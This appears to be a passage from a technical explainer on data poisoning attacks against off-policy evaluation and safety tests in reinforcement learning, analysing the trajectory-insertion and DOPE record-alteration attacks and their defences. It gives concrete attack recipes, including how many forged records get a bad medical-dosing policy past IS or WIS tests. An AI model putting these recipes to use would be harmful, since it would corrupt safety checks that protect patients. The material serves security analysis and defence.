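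A similar check works for any pair of policies. If πb can take every action that πe might take, the average importance weight under πb is 1, so on average at most one genuine trajectory in 1,024 can have a weight of 1,024 or more. The check requires the true probabilities of πb, not estimates fitted to the poisoned records.

Exact duplicates are even easier to find when the records contain detailed measurements, because two patients are unlikely to have the same ten glucose readings to the decimal. On a 3 × 3 grid, genuine trajectories often repeat, so duplicates are weak evidence of poisoning.

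The attacker doesn't need exact duplicates. Only the weight and the return enter the formulas, so it can vary any detail that doesn't change those two numbers. In the diabetes experiment, each policy draws each setting from a triangular distribution over the same range, but the two policies' peaks are in different places. Beyond πe's peak, on the side away from πb's, both densities fall in a straight line to zero at the same endpoint, so their ratio is constant there. It is also the largest ratio anywhere in the range. The attacker could then insert k different pairs of settings, all with the maximum weight. The return of 1 would still stand out, because πb's average return in that experiment was only about 0.22.

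Inserting several copies of a trajectory can even hide them from some checks. Gottesman and colleagues flagged a record if removing it would change the estimate by more than 5%. In the worked example with WIS, removing a lone copy of H* changes the estimate by 38%. With four copies, removing any one changes it by only about 4%, because the other three keep the estimate high. At that threshold, a check that removes one trajectory at a time would miss all four, though a search for duplicates or large weights would find them immediately.

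With IS, an impossibly high estimate can reveal the attack. No policy can have a value above 1, but the margin in the worked example is about 32, so the bad policy can pass only if its estimated value is above 32. In the grid experiment, the lower bound under attack reached the order of 10²⁹. A clean IS estimate can also exceed 1 by chance, but a valid 95% lower bound should do so at most 5% of the time. Someone still has to check the number, because the safety test returns only "accept" or "reject". A program that acts on this output could adopt a policy with an estimated value of 33 without anyone seeing the estimate. WIS estimates always stay between 0 and 1, so they can't reveal an attack this way.

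### The price of hiding

Ozisik and Thomas ask which trajectories move the bound most, and their model doesn't penalise the attacker for choosing ones that are easy to detect. Lobo and colleagues account for concealment by limiting the changes an attacker can make, but those limits don't require an altered state to follow plausibly from the one before it.

An attacker can make its inserted trajectories less conspicuous by giving them smaller weights, but it then needs more of them to have the same effect. Suppose it never uses a weight above 64. With WIS, sixteen trajectories of weight 64 and return 1 produce the same estimate as one copy of H*, because only the total inserted weight matters. A clean dataset of 1,500 trajectories could contain as many as 23 with weights of 64 or more on average, so sixteen extra ones might not attract attention. With IS, sixteen such trajectories have nearly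 the same effect as one copy of H*.

An attacker who stays within the range of the genuine data needs far more false trajectories when episodes are long. In the mountain-car data, the largest genuine weighted return was roughly eight million times smaller than the largest possible one, so such an attacker would need about eight million false trajectories to add as much to the IS sum as a single H*.

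A defender can base a guarantee on H* even though it is conspicuous. If k copies of H* can't raise a Hoeffding bound by more than α, no better-disguised set of k trajectories can either. But the same calculation can greatly overstate how much an attacker could raise the bound with trajectories that have to get past someone checking the data.

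## How many inserted trajectories does it take to pass a bad policy?

It takes very few inserted trajectories to pass a bad policy if nobody inspects the records. Ozisik and Thomas ran safety tests on datasets of 1,500 genuine trajectories. One copy of the optimal trajectory H* was enough to get a bad policy past the WIS test, and 49 copies were enough for the IS test. Most of the apparent safety advantage of IS comes from how loose its bound is to begin with.

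### What α-security guarantees

On clean data, a sound safety test accepts a bad policy with probability below δ. After an attack this may no longer be true. Suppose the defender compensates by raising the threshold, so that πe passes only if its lower bound reaches the value of πb plus an extra amount α. The test is α-secure, for given policies and given n and k, if no attack can push the probability of accepting the bad policy back up to δ:

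Pr( bound after attack ≥ value of πb + α ) < δ, for every way of inserting k trajectories

The probability is over the random draw of the genuine data. A smaller α means a more robust test. The definition assumes that πe is worse than πb, that πb gives nonzero probability to every action πe might take, and that the test's error rate stays below δ when the data are clean.

WIS has no proof of that last property, because its terms aren't independent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. (A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper doubted that the inequality suited either estimator, because IS can be unbounded and WIS is biased. The worry about IS doesn't apply here, since i* is finite when episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many states and actions.) To cover WIS as well, Ozisik and Thomas defined a weaker property, quasi-α-security:

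Pr( bound after attack ≥ value of πb + α ) ≤ Pr( clean bound ≥ value of πb )

Quasi-security compares the attacked test with the same test on clean data and does not guarantee an error rate below δ. If the clean WIS test wrongly accepts some policy 20% of the time, a quasi-secure test may also accept it 20% of the time under attack, at the higher threshold. If a test keeps its error rate below δ on clean data, quasi-security implies the stronger property.

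Both properties hold if inserting k trajectories into any dataset never raises the lower bound by more than α. Every attacked dataset that passes at the raised threshold would then also have passed at the original threshold before the attack. So the practical question is how far k trajectories can raise the bound.

### The largest possible increase

The best attack is k copies of H*, with weight i* and return 1, so the increase on a particular dataset is the bound with those copies minus the bound without them. Write β for the sum of the genuine weights, as before, and S for the amount by which the extra records shrink the square root in the margin:

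S = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

Then

IS increase = k/(n + k) · (i* − clean estimate) + i*·S

WIS increase = k·i*/(β + k·i*) · (1 − clean estimate) + S

In the worked example, adding one copy of H* raises the IS bound by 0.69, from −32.0 to −31.3, and the policy still fails by a wide margin. The same copy raises the WIS bound by only 0.24, from 0.37 to 0.61, but that is enough for the policy to pass.

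A guarantee has to cover every dataset that πb could have produced, including the one on which the attack works best. Finding that dataset would require knowing which trajectories are possible, and so how patients respond to doses. The defender doesn't know this, so nobody can compute the smallest valid α exactly. (Some valid α always exists, because no policy passes an infinitely high threshold.) Ozisik and Thomas instead search over all datasets that any policy could have produced, which gives an upper limit they call α′.

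For IS, the increase is largest when every genuine return is 0. For WIS, the genuine trajectories should also carry as little weight as possible. Ozisik and Thomas set all but one of the genuine weights to zero and the last to i_min, the smallest weight that any trajectory can have. The results are

IS: α′ = i* · [ S + k/(n + k) ]

WIS: α′ = S + k·i*/(i_min + k·i*)

For one insertion in the worked example, α′ is 0.69 for IS and 1.00 for WIS. The IS figure almost exactly matches the actual increase. The WIS figure is four times too high because it is calculated as if the genuine data had practically no weight, although their weights average 1.

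The WIS formula is also inconsistent. If i_min is the smallest possible weight, the other genuine weights can't be zero unless i_min is zero too, so the genuine weights must total at least n·i_min. This makes no practical difference in the worked example, where i_min is about 1/59,000, but it matters a lot when two policies are nearly identical and every weight is close to 1. One false trajectory among 1,501 can then raise the weighted average by at most about 0.0007, but the formula gives 0.5.

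Ozisik and Thomas suggest that a practitioner choosing between two candidate policies might prefer the one with the lower α′. This is sensible for IS, because α′ is proportional to i* and so is lower for the candidate closer to πb. For WIS, the formula never gives less than 0.5 and usually gives about 1, so it is little help in choosing between candidates.

Another gap separates α′ from the smallest valid α. Ozisik and Thomas treat the largest increase on any dataset that πb could produce as the smallest valid α, but it is only an upper limit on that value. In the worked example, after one insertion, the genuine weighted returns would have to average about 32 for the bad policy to pass the IS test, and their expected value is 0.4. Because these returns are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that their average reaches 80 times its expected value with probability at most 1/80, or 1.25%.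 That is below δ, so the IS test satisfies the definition with α = 0, even though α′ is 0.69.

Because values lie between 0 and 1, an α of 1 or more is pointless for WIS. The raised threshold would be above 1, so no policy could pass. For IS, the test can still reach a correct verdict when α is large. In the worked example, thirty copies of H* raise the IS bound by about 20, but the bound started at −32, so the test still rejects the policy.

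This is why α′ is a poor way to compare the two estimators. Ozisik and Thomas note that α′ is usually far larger for IS, and they immediately warn readers not to conclude that WIS is more robust. The verdict also depends on how much worse πe is than πb and on how accurate the clean bound was. (They describe the IS value as roughly the WIS value multiplied by i*. That leaves out the factor k/(n + k). With one insertion among 1,500 records, IS has the larger α′ only when i* is above about 1,480.)

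### The experiments

Ozisik and Thomas tested both estimators in the two environments described earlier, the 3 × 3 grid and the insulin calculator. The calculator has two settings to choose, one from 5 to 50 and the other from 1 to 31. Its returns came from a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with one virtual adult as the patient.

They used one pair of policies for each environment. According to their conference poster, *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they picked the policies at random. They ran each policy 10,000 times to estimate its true value. On the grid, πb was worth about 0.797 and πe about 0.728. In the diabetes simulator, the values were 0.218 and 0.145. Because πe is worse than πb in both environments, a sound test should reject it.

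Each trial combined 1,500 trajectories generated by πb with k copies of the optimal trajectory, then compared the resulting lower bound with the value of πb. Averaged over 750 trials, the WIS bound first exceeded that value at k = 1 and the IS bound at k = 49, in both environments. Forty-nine false trajectories make up 3.2% of the enlarged dataset.

The trials varied little around the average. The bad policy passed in about 0% of them before the crossing and about 100% after it.

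A short calculation shows why one insertion was enough for WIS. Suppose the genuine weights sum to 1,500 and the clean estimates equal the true values. A single false trajectory with a return of 1 then needs a weight of about 880 to pass the bad policy on the grid, and about 210 in the diabetes simulator. The largest possible weight on the grid is far greater than 880, because the agent can repeat the same move many times.

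It is more puzzling that both environments break at 49 inserted trajectories. They have different values and very different weights, and one has long episodes while the other has a single decision, so the match would be a strange coincidence.

### Where the number 49 comes from

The number follows from the formula for the IS bound. After the attack, the bad policy passes if

(G + k·i*) / (n + k) − i* · √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ≥ value of πb

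where G is the sum of the genuine weighted returns. Divide everything by i*. If i* is very large, the genuine data and the value of πb become negligible, and what remains is

k / (n + k) > √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) )

or, after multiplying both sides by n + k,

k > √( (n + k) · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

The condition does not involve states, rewards or policies. With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 48.2, so the attacker needs at least 49 copies, which is the number Ozisik and Thomas found. With δ = 0.01, the other typical value, the attacker would need 60.

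This also explains the abrupt change from 0% to 100%. The margin and the false trajectories contribute the same amounts in every trial, and both amounts are much larger than the genuine patients' contribution. In the worked example, the IS estimate after 49 insertions is 32.8, and the 1,500 genuine trajectories contribute only 0.39 of that. The lower bound is 0.29 with 48 copies and 0.94 with 49. If every genuine patient had a return of 0, the bound with 49 copies would still be 0.55, so they would pass even the worst possible policy. With WIS, passing that policy would take two copies. Ozisik and Thomas describe such tests as completely broken, because an attacker can make the worst policy look like the best.

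For the policies in the worked example, i* doubles with every step of the episode. The following calculation keeps n at 1,500, the clean estimate at 0.4 and the value of πb at 0.5:

| Steps in the episode | i* | Copies needed, WIS | Copies needed, IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 207 | 167 |
| 5 | 32 | 14 | 54 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 49 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 | 49 |

With one-step episodes, the attacker has to supply about a tenth of all the records, and IS is slightly easier to fool than WIS. Longer episodes make both tests much easier to fool. The number of inserted trajectories needed to fool IS stops falling at 49 because a larger i* increases the attacker's contribution and the margin in the same proportion.

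Collecting more data gives limited protection. By the same rule, an attacker facing 150,000 genuine trajectories needs about 475 copies. The dataset is 100 times larger, but the attacker needs only about ten times as many false records, and their share falls from 3.2% to 0.3%. This is because the margin the attacker must overcome shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A defender who expects a fixed percentage of records to be bad should therefore worry more about a large dataset than a small one.

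### Why IS isn't the safer choice

In the experiments, IS withstands 48 insertions and WIS withstands none, but Ozisik and Thomas caution against choosing IS on that basis alone. They explain that WIS estimates a policy's value more accurately, so its bound lies close to the true value and a small change is enough to alter whether the policy passes.

The IS test is hard to fool mainly because it is hard to pass. In the worked example, with 1,500 trajectories, it rejects even a policy with a perfect estimate. A rule that always kept πb would resist insertions even better, but it would also reject every policy that improves on πb.

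Thomas and colleagues saw this problem with clean data in an online advertising simulator they built from a large company's website records. The new policy was better than the old one, with about 0.086 clicks per user against 0.0765. With their own inequality, they needed two million trajectories to establish the improvement with 95% confidence. The Hoeffding bound never rose above −22, even with about 20 million trajectories.

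A fairer comparison would use enough data for both tests to be useful. Earlier, the worked example showed that a good policy with a value of 0.6 needs about 157 million trajectories to pass the IS test. The next table gives the number of copies of H* that would pass the *bad* policy at that size and at others:

| Genuine trajectories | Clean IS bound | Copies needed, IS | Copies needed, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
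| 1,500 | −32 | 49 | 1 |
| 150,000 | −2.8 | 490 | 31 |
| 157 million | 0.30 | about 30,700 | about 30,700 |
| 15.7 billion | 0.39 | about 1.7 million | about 3.1 million |

(The 490 in the second row is a little above the 475 from the general rule because the other terms are not yet negligible at an i* of 1,024.) IS loses its advantage by the time an honest user could get a good policy approved, and with still more data it becomes the easier target. Once the margins are negligible, the attacker has to raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5, which takes about one false record in 10,000 with IS and one in 5,000 with WIS. WIS requires more because the inserted weight also enlarges the denominator.

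Evaluators can use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, but this removes the accidental protection of a loose one. In the t-test example from the previous section, one copy of H* lowered the bound, but three copies raise it to 0.502, just enough to pass the bad policy. The estimator is still IS and there are still 1,500 genuine trajectories, so the change of margin alone reduces the number of copies needed from 49 to 3. Later work has moved further from margins based on i*. For single decisions, *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes lower bounds that don't require the largest weight to be known.

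The choice of bound also matters for WIS, where a better one can help the defender. The WIS margin in these experiments depends only on the number of records, so it stays at 0.03 even when one record holds 41% of the weight. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* gives a bound for single decisions that either succeed or fail, with a margin that grows when a few records dominate. In a problem of that kind with the same weights as the worked example, one record of weight 1,024 would make the margin larger than the estimate. The lower bound would then drop to 0, and the bad policy would fail. So a single record defeats WIS in these experiments partly because they pair it with a margin that was never valid for it.

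People who evaluate medical policies mostly can't use plain importance sampling anyway. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Returns could only lie between −100 and 100, but the estimates from unweighted methods varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. They therefore used weighted versions, but warned that this instability is also a reason to distrust the weighted results.

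WIS is still used for this task. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used a version of it to compare sepsis policies on a test set of about 2,750 intensive care stays. They also reported the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. For the policies they selected, it ranged from 2 to about 431.

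If all 1,500 genuine weights in the worked example were equal to 1, a single copy of H* would cut the effective sample size from 1,500 to about 6. That would be a clear warning in a dataset where the effective sample size is normally high, but in sepsis records values that low occur without any attacker. Sun and Tang also found that the candidate policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimates close to 100, the score for a patient who survives, while the doctors' own treatment scored 94. A few heavily weighted survivors can make a policy look nearly perfect, just as a few copies of H* would. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies on their validation data, but 11 of the 32 policies they chose fell below it on the test set.

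## How does an attacker choose small changes to real records?

An attacker who can only edit genuine records has to work out which ones to change, and by how much. Lobo and colleagues developed a method for this called DOPE (data poisoning attacks on off-policy evaluation). The attacker computes an influence score for each record, the rate at which the value estimate changes when that record changes slightly, and then alters the records with the largest scores. In their experiments, altering about 5% of the recorded states shifted one estimate by more than 340%. But the WIS estimate barely moved in four of the five tasks, even though a single inserted trajectory can break it.

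### The evaluator fits a model to the altered data

For every estimator that Lobo and colleagues attack, the evaluator fits a value function, the probabilities of πb, or both to the logged dataset. An altered record therefore affects the result directly, by entering the formula, and indirectly, by changing the fitted model that the evaluator applies to all the other records.

The effect through the model can be large. Suppose that in the worked example, 10,000 of the 15,000 steps have high blood sugar, and patients received the large dose in 4,000 of them. An evaluator who estimates πb by counting gets the correct probability of 0.4. Suppose the attacker then finds 750 large-dose steps with readings just above the cutoff for "high" and moves the readings just below it. The evaluator now counts 3,250 large doses in 9,250 steps and estimates a probability of 0.35. The ratio for the large dose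 rises from 2 to 2.28. A trajectory that the attacker didn't alter, with ten large doses at high blood sugar, now has a weight of about 3,700 instead of 1,024.

To state the general problem, write x for the part of the records that the attacker can change, Δ for the changes, θ for the parameters of the evaluator's model and V(θ, x) for the value estimate. L is the loss, the measure of poor fit that the evaluator minimises when choosing θ. The attacker, who knows all of these, wants to

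maximise V(θ_new, x + Δ) − V(θ_old, x)

where θ_new minimises L(θ, x + Δ) and θ_old minimises L(θ, x)

The attacker has two constraints. The *size limit* caps the change to each record, and the *share altered* caps the fraction of records changed.

Choosing the changes is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker can't judge a set of changes without working out how they will alter the evaluator's fitted model. Solving it exactly is infeasible. The number of ways to choose 750 steps out of 15,000 has nearly 1,300 digits, and the attacker would have to optimise the changes and refit the model for every choice. Even once the records are chosen, the problem is still hard, because the evaluator's fitting problem is nonlinear and two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always solves them.

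### How the attacker computes influence scores

Lobo and colleagues replace the estimate with a straight-line (first-order) approximation around the clean data:

change in V ≈ I₁·Δ₁ + I₂·Δ₂ + …

Each influence score Iᵢ is a list of slopes, one for every number in the record that the attacker can change. It has a direct part and a part that works through the model:

Iᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ + ∂V/∂θ · ∂θ/∂xᵢ

The last factor, the response of the fitted parameters to one record, is the difficult one. There is usually no formula for θ, which is just whatever value minimises the loss. But at a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, and when a record changes, the evaluator's refit moves θ until the slope is zero again. For a small change, this means that

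H · dθ + (∂²L/∂θ∂xᵢ) · dxᵢ = 0, so ∂θ/∂xᵢ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂xᵢ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to θ, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a slight push from one record can move the parameters a long way, and the inverse H⁻¹ is large in that direction. (The main text of the paper leaves out the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.)

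A simple model shows that the formula works. Suppose θ is the average of 100 readings, which the evaluator finds by minimising the sum of the squared differences (θ − xᵢ)². Then H is 200 and the mixed derivative is −2, so the formula gives 2/200, or 0.01. This is correct because raising one of 100 readings by 1 raises their average by 0.01.

Inverting H directly takes on the order of P³ operations for a model with P parameters. Lobo and colleagues avoid this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∂V/∂θ once and reusing it for every record. Qiu and colleagues start from a similar inverse-Hessian formula in their attack on learning, but they drop H⁻¹ because it takes too much computation for deep networks, and so they rank records by temporal-difference error alone.

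The method requires the loss and the estimate to be smooth. It can't handle the counting example above, where a reading that crosses the cutoff makes the count jump. Lobo and colleagues fit πb by logistic regression instead, which changes gradually as the data change. Their πe always picks one action in each state, so they replace it with a smooth version that gives almost all the probability to that action.

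### Which records to alter, and by how much

Under the straight-line approximation, the gain from changing one record doesn't depend on what the attacker does to the others, so the attacker can work out the best change for each record separately, then change only the records with the largest gains. Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the solution in closed form.

In this example, a dataset has three records with two numbers each. The attacker may alter only one record, and can change its numbers by at most 0.1.

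| Record | Influence score | Best change | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−2, 4) | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.6 |

The attacker moves each number by the full 0.1 in whichever direction raises the estimate, so the gain is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute slopes. They choose the third record.

The best change depends on how the evaluator or attacker measures size. If 0.1 limits the straight-line length of the change, the attacker moves the third record in proportion to its slopes, by about (−0.045, +0.089), for a gain of 0.45. If 0.1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, as it does in most of the paper's experiments, the attacker changes only the number with the steepest slope, by (0, +0.1), for a gain of 0.4. The theorem covers all three cases. If the size limit uses the p-norm, the attacker ranks records by the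 q-norm of their influence scores, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The third record gives the largest gain under every limit here, but in other datasets the best record can depend on the limit. Changing a record with slopes (3, 3) gains more than changing one with slopes (0, 5) when the limit applies to each number separately, but less when it applies to the sum.

The slopes are exact only for tiny changes, so the attacker then multiplies all the changes by a common factor between 0 and 1, recomputes the estimate, and keeps the largest factor that still moves the estimate in the intended direction.

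### Why the measured damage is a lower bound

DOPE produces changes that a real attacker could make within the limits, so the shift in the estimate, measured after the evaluator has refitted the model, is a lower bound on what the best possible attack could achieve. The predicted gain of 0.6 in the example is not a lower bound, because the real gain could be smaller.

A recent follow-up, *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026), shows how far off such a prediction can be. Kim studies an attacker who adds plausible records to a doubly robust estimate of a treatment's effect, where each patient receives a single decision. If the evaluator's models stay fixed, the total damage is the sum of the damage from each added record. Kim proves that choosing the most damaging candidate records then gives the exact optimum, even when nested caps limit how many records each contributor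 or site can supply. When the evaluator refits the models, Kim uses an influence score that combines a record's direct effect with its effect through the refit, much as Lobo and colleagues do. In an example where the true effect is positive, this score predicted that two added records would turn the estimate negative, but with a full refit it took four.

Ranking records one at a time can also miss the most damaging set. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) look at which records an analyst would have to remove to change a regression slope the most. In one example with five points, the single point whose removal changes the slope most isn't among the three that change it most when removed together. An attacker who starts with that point never finds the best three. This happens because the slope is a ratio of two sums, and each removal shrinks the denominator, which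 amplifies the effect of the others.

WIS is a ratio of two sums too. If the evaluator knows πb and an attacker deletes a set of trajectories, the estimate rises by exactly

sum of w·(clean estimate − g) over the deleted trajectories / (β − sum of their weights)

where β is again the sum of all the genuine weights. This has the same form as the effect that Konrad and Kuschnig maximise. Their algorithm finds the best set of a given size by repeatedly scoring all the records, taking the top k and updating the scores. The same approach would therefore find the best trajectories to delete, and with small modifications the best ones to replace with copies of H*, which Ozisik and Thomas didn't work out.

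Lobo and colleagues' own results give some evidence that DOPE isn't optimal. They tried a variant that projects each influence score onto the set of permitted changes instead of using the theorem's solution, and neither version was consistently better. If the straight-line approximation were accurate, the theorem's solution could never do worse than the variant.

The bound is tight when the attacker alters only rewards. The straight-line approximation is then exact for all five estimators in the study, because the importance weights don't depend on rewards and the fitted value function is linear in them. Theorem 4.1 gives the best possible attack in this case. But in the experiments the attacker altered only states, so the results could understate the danger.

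### What the experiments found

Lobo and colleagues used five simulated tasks: giving chemotherapy for a growing tumour, choosing among four HIV treatments, crossing a continuous grid, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and driving a weak car up a hill (Mountain Car). In each task, they trained a policy, πe. Their πb follows πe except that it acts at random in 5% of steps, or 10% in the HIV task.

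The table shows how much the attack changed the estimate from each of five estimators, as a percentage of its clean value, with 95% confidence intervals. The size limit on the changes to the data was half the typical distance between two recorded states. BRM is the direct method that uses Bellman residual minimisation, WIS is weighted importance sampling, PDIS is per-decision importance sampling, CPDIS is the weighted version of PDIS, and WDR is a weighted doubly robust estimator.

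| Task | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.85–0.97 | 0.69 | 9–11 | 0.48–0.58 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.09–0.24 | 140–893 |
| Grid | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5 billion–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

The paper's headline results, errors above 340% in HIV and of 100% in Mountain Car, seem to come from BRM and WIS respectively.

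The paper is inconsistent about how many records the attacker altered. The share is 3% to 5% of the states in the introduction, 0.05 and then "0.05%" in the results section, and 1.0 in the caption of this table. HIV has 50,000 recorded steps, so 5% is 2,500 steps, 0.05% is 25, and a share of 1.0 would be all of them. The most plausible figure is 5%, because a separate HIV experiment with a stated share of 0.05 had errors of 334% for BRM and 118% for WDR, close to those in the table even though πb acted at random slightly less often.

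Lobo and colleagues conclude that BRM, PDIS and WDR are generally the least robust estimators, and WIS and CPDIS the most robust. This ranking isn't a safe guide for choosing an estimator, because much of it is reversed in Mountain Car, and the BRM and WDR estimates barely changed in Cartpole. Those are the only tasks in which the linear value function used features from a trained neural network instead of the raw states. These features may have made the value function harder to disturb, but Lobo and colleagues didn't test this.

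The error for PDIS in Cartpole is enormous because PDIS multiplies a reward at step 100 by 100 ratios. If an attacker shifts the fitted πb so that each ratio rises by a fifth, that reward counts more than 80 million times as much. WIS and CPDIS divide by the sum of the weights, so an increase that all trajectories share cancels out. An evaluator would surely notice an estimate tens of millions of times too large, but could easily accept the PDIS estimate in the cancer task, which is off by 9–11%.

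To find out which parts of DOPE matter, Lobo and colleagues compared it with three simpler attacks. Random changes to random records had little effect. Neither did changes that made the evaluator's model fit as badly as possible, since a worse fit doesn't necessarily push the value estimate in the direction the attacker wants. The third attack chose records at random but changed each one in the direction given by the theorem. In the cancer and HIV tasks, it did nearly as much damage as DOPE. Lobo and colleagues suspect that all the records in those tasks have similar influence scores, so it would hardly matter which ones an attacker chose.

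Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for attacks on learning, where the choice of records mattered a great deal. Changing random records in a harmful direction reduced their walking robot's score from 3,718 to 2,129, and making the same kind of change to the records with the largest temporal-difference errors reduced it to 929.

### How small are the small changes?

Half the typical distance between two states isn't always a small change. Lobo and colleagues measure both the distance and the size limit by adding up the absolute differences across all the numbers in a state, and the attacker's best plan is to spend the whole allowance on one number. If a patient's state consists of six independent measurements with equal spread and roughly normal distributions, the attacker can shift one of them by about 3.5 standard deviations. A shift that large would often produce an implausible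 reading. (The attack may use less than the full allowance, because the final check can scale the changes down.)

Lobo and colleagues tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could find the altered records. For the attack on WDR, the results were:

| Task | Isolation forest: altered records flagged | Isolation forest: genuine records flagged | Local outlier factor: altered records flagged | Local outlier factor: genuine records flagged |
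|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| HIV | 47% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| Grid | 100% | 90% | 1% | 7% |

They conclude that the altered records are hard to tell apart from genuine ones. This is clearly right for the local outlier factor, which compares each record with its nearest neighbours and did no better than chance. It seems too pessimistic for the isolation forest in the cancer task, where an evaluator could catch every altered record by checking the 30% of records that the detector flagged. That would be a lot of work with 15,000 steps, but far less than checking them all.

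### Why does one insertion break WIS when small alterations mostly don't?

Lobo and colleagues suggest that WIS resists their attack because dividing by the sum of the weights makes each record less important. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ozisik and Thomas's WIS divides by the same sum and fails after one insertion. The two studies differ in several other ways, some much more important than others.

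An attacker who inserts trajectories can give them a return of 1, but Lobo and colleagues' attacker changes only states, so every return remains genuine. WIS is a weighted average of these returns, so it must stay between the lowest and the highest. If all the patients in the worked example had returns between 0.35 and 0.45, no change to their recorded states could raise the WIS estimate to πb's 0.5. The size limit restricts the attacker further, because small shifts in the states can change a trajectory's weight only by a limited amount.

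Ozisik and Thomas assume that the evaluator knows πb, so the largest possible weight is fixed before the attack. Lobo and colleagues' evaluator estimates πb from the altered records, so the attacker can also influence every weight in the dataset by changing that estimate. But much of what the attacker gains this way cancels in WIS. For example, if every ratio rises by 2%, all ten-step weights and the IS estimate rise by 22%, while the WIS estimate stays the same.

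Lobo and colleagues also put a floor of 0.01 under the estimated probabilities of πb, while Ozisik and Thomas do not. This difference probably explains very little, because the floor still allows a ratio of 100 at every step, and the true ratios in these tasks never exceed about 1.08. Lobo and colleagues point out that an attacker can build a huge weight by pushing many probabilities toward the floor at once.

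The distance between the two policies matters most. In the worked example, the policies differ enough to give H* a weight of 1,024. Lobo and colleagues chose tasks in which πb nearly always does what πe would do, in order to study cases where the estimators are hard to attack. In these tasks, H* is a trajectory in which πb follows πe at every step, with a return of 1, and many genuine trajectories have the same weight. The next table shows how much of the total weight a single inserted copy of H* would hold in four of the tasks if the evaluator knew πb. The calculation assumes full-length episodes and random actions that can coincide with πe's choice.

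| Task | Largest weight, i* | Genuine trajectories that follow πe throughout | Share of total weight held by one inserted H* | Error in WIS under DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2.1 | 234 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.69% |
| Grid | 3.5 | 141 of 500 | 0.7% | 0% |
| HIV | 49 | 20 of 1,000 | 5% | 0–0.1% |
| Mountain Car | 162 | 1 or 2 of 250 | 39% | 100% |

In the cancer task, even Ozisik and Thomas's attack would hardly change the WIS estimate with one insertion. In Mountain Car, the only task in which small alterations defeat WIS, one copy of H* would hold 39% of the weight, almost the same as the 41% in the worked example. So the two studies don't really contradict each other. WIS is fragile when a few trajectories carry most of the weight, which is more likely when episodes are long or the policies differ greatly.

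The exact 100% figure for Mountain Car is still suspicious. In the standard version of the task, the car loses a point at every step, so every return is negative. Lobo and colleagues set the attack to raise the estimate, and a 100% rise from a negative number ends at exactly 0, which no weighted average of negative returns can reach. The attack may have altered at least one step in each important trajectory so that the recorded action no longer matched πe's choice. All the weights would then shrink to nearly zero, and a program that guards against dividing by zero could return 0. If so, the attack destroyed the estimate without replacing it with a believable false one.

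An error near zero can also be misleading. Lobo and colleagues repeated the HIV experiment with a πb that acted at random in 25% of the steps. Under the same assumptions as the table, the chance that any of the 1,000 trajectories follows πe throughout is only about 3%, so the one or two trajectories closest to πe probably carry nearly all the weight. This should make WIS extremely fragile, yet its measured error was 0.0%.

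The slopes that DOPE relies on can explain this. When the weight of trajectory i rises by a small percentage, WIS changes in proportion to

(share of the total weight held by i) × (gᵢ − WIS estimate)

If one trajectory holds all the weight, the WIS estimate equals that trajectory's return, so the second factor is zero for that trajectory and the first is zero for all the others. Every influence score is then zero, and an attacker using DOPE finds nothing worth changing. An attacker could still change the estimate by inserting a copy of H* or by altering the data enough to make a different genuine trajectory dominate.

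## How much must the attacker know?

An attacker who inserts trajectories needs to know little more than where the two policies differ. An attacker who alters real records with DOPE needs the whole logged dataset and a working copy of the evaluator's method. Attackers with less knowledge than DOPE requires have badly damaged policy learning, but most of those results don't apply directly to evaluation.

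### Seven things the attacker may know

Ozisik and Thomas assume the attacker knows all seven items that go into the safety test. The table shows which ones the attacker uses against a Hoeffding test.

| Item | Helps to choose the trajectory | Helps to work out how many copies are enough |
|---|---|---|
| πb | Yes | Yes |
| πe | Yes | Yes |
| Value of πb | No | Yes |
| Type of confidence bound | No | Yes |
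| IS or WIS | No | Yes |
| δ | No | Yes |
| Logged dataset | No | Yes |

The optimal trajectory H* repeats the state and action with the largest ratio πe/πb, so the attacker does not need to know the rest of either policy. The attacker also needs to know the episode length and the reward range. Neither is on the list, but anyone who knows the format of the records would probably know both.

The attacker doesn't even need to get the ratio exactly right. Suppose the attacker in the worked example misjudges the policies and repeats a pair with a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. The weight drops from 1,024 to 357, so it takes two copies instead of one to get the bad policy past the WIS test.

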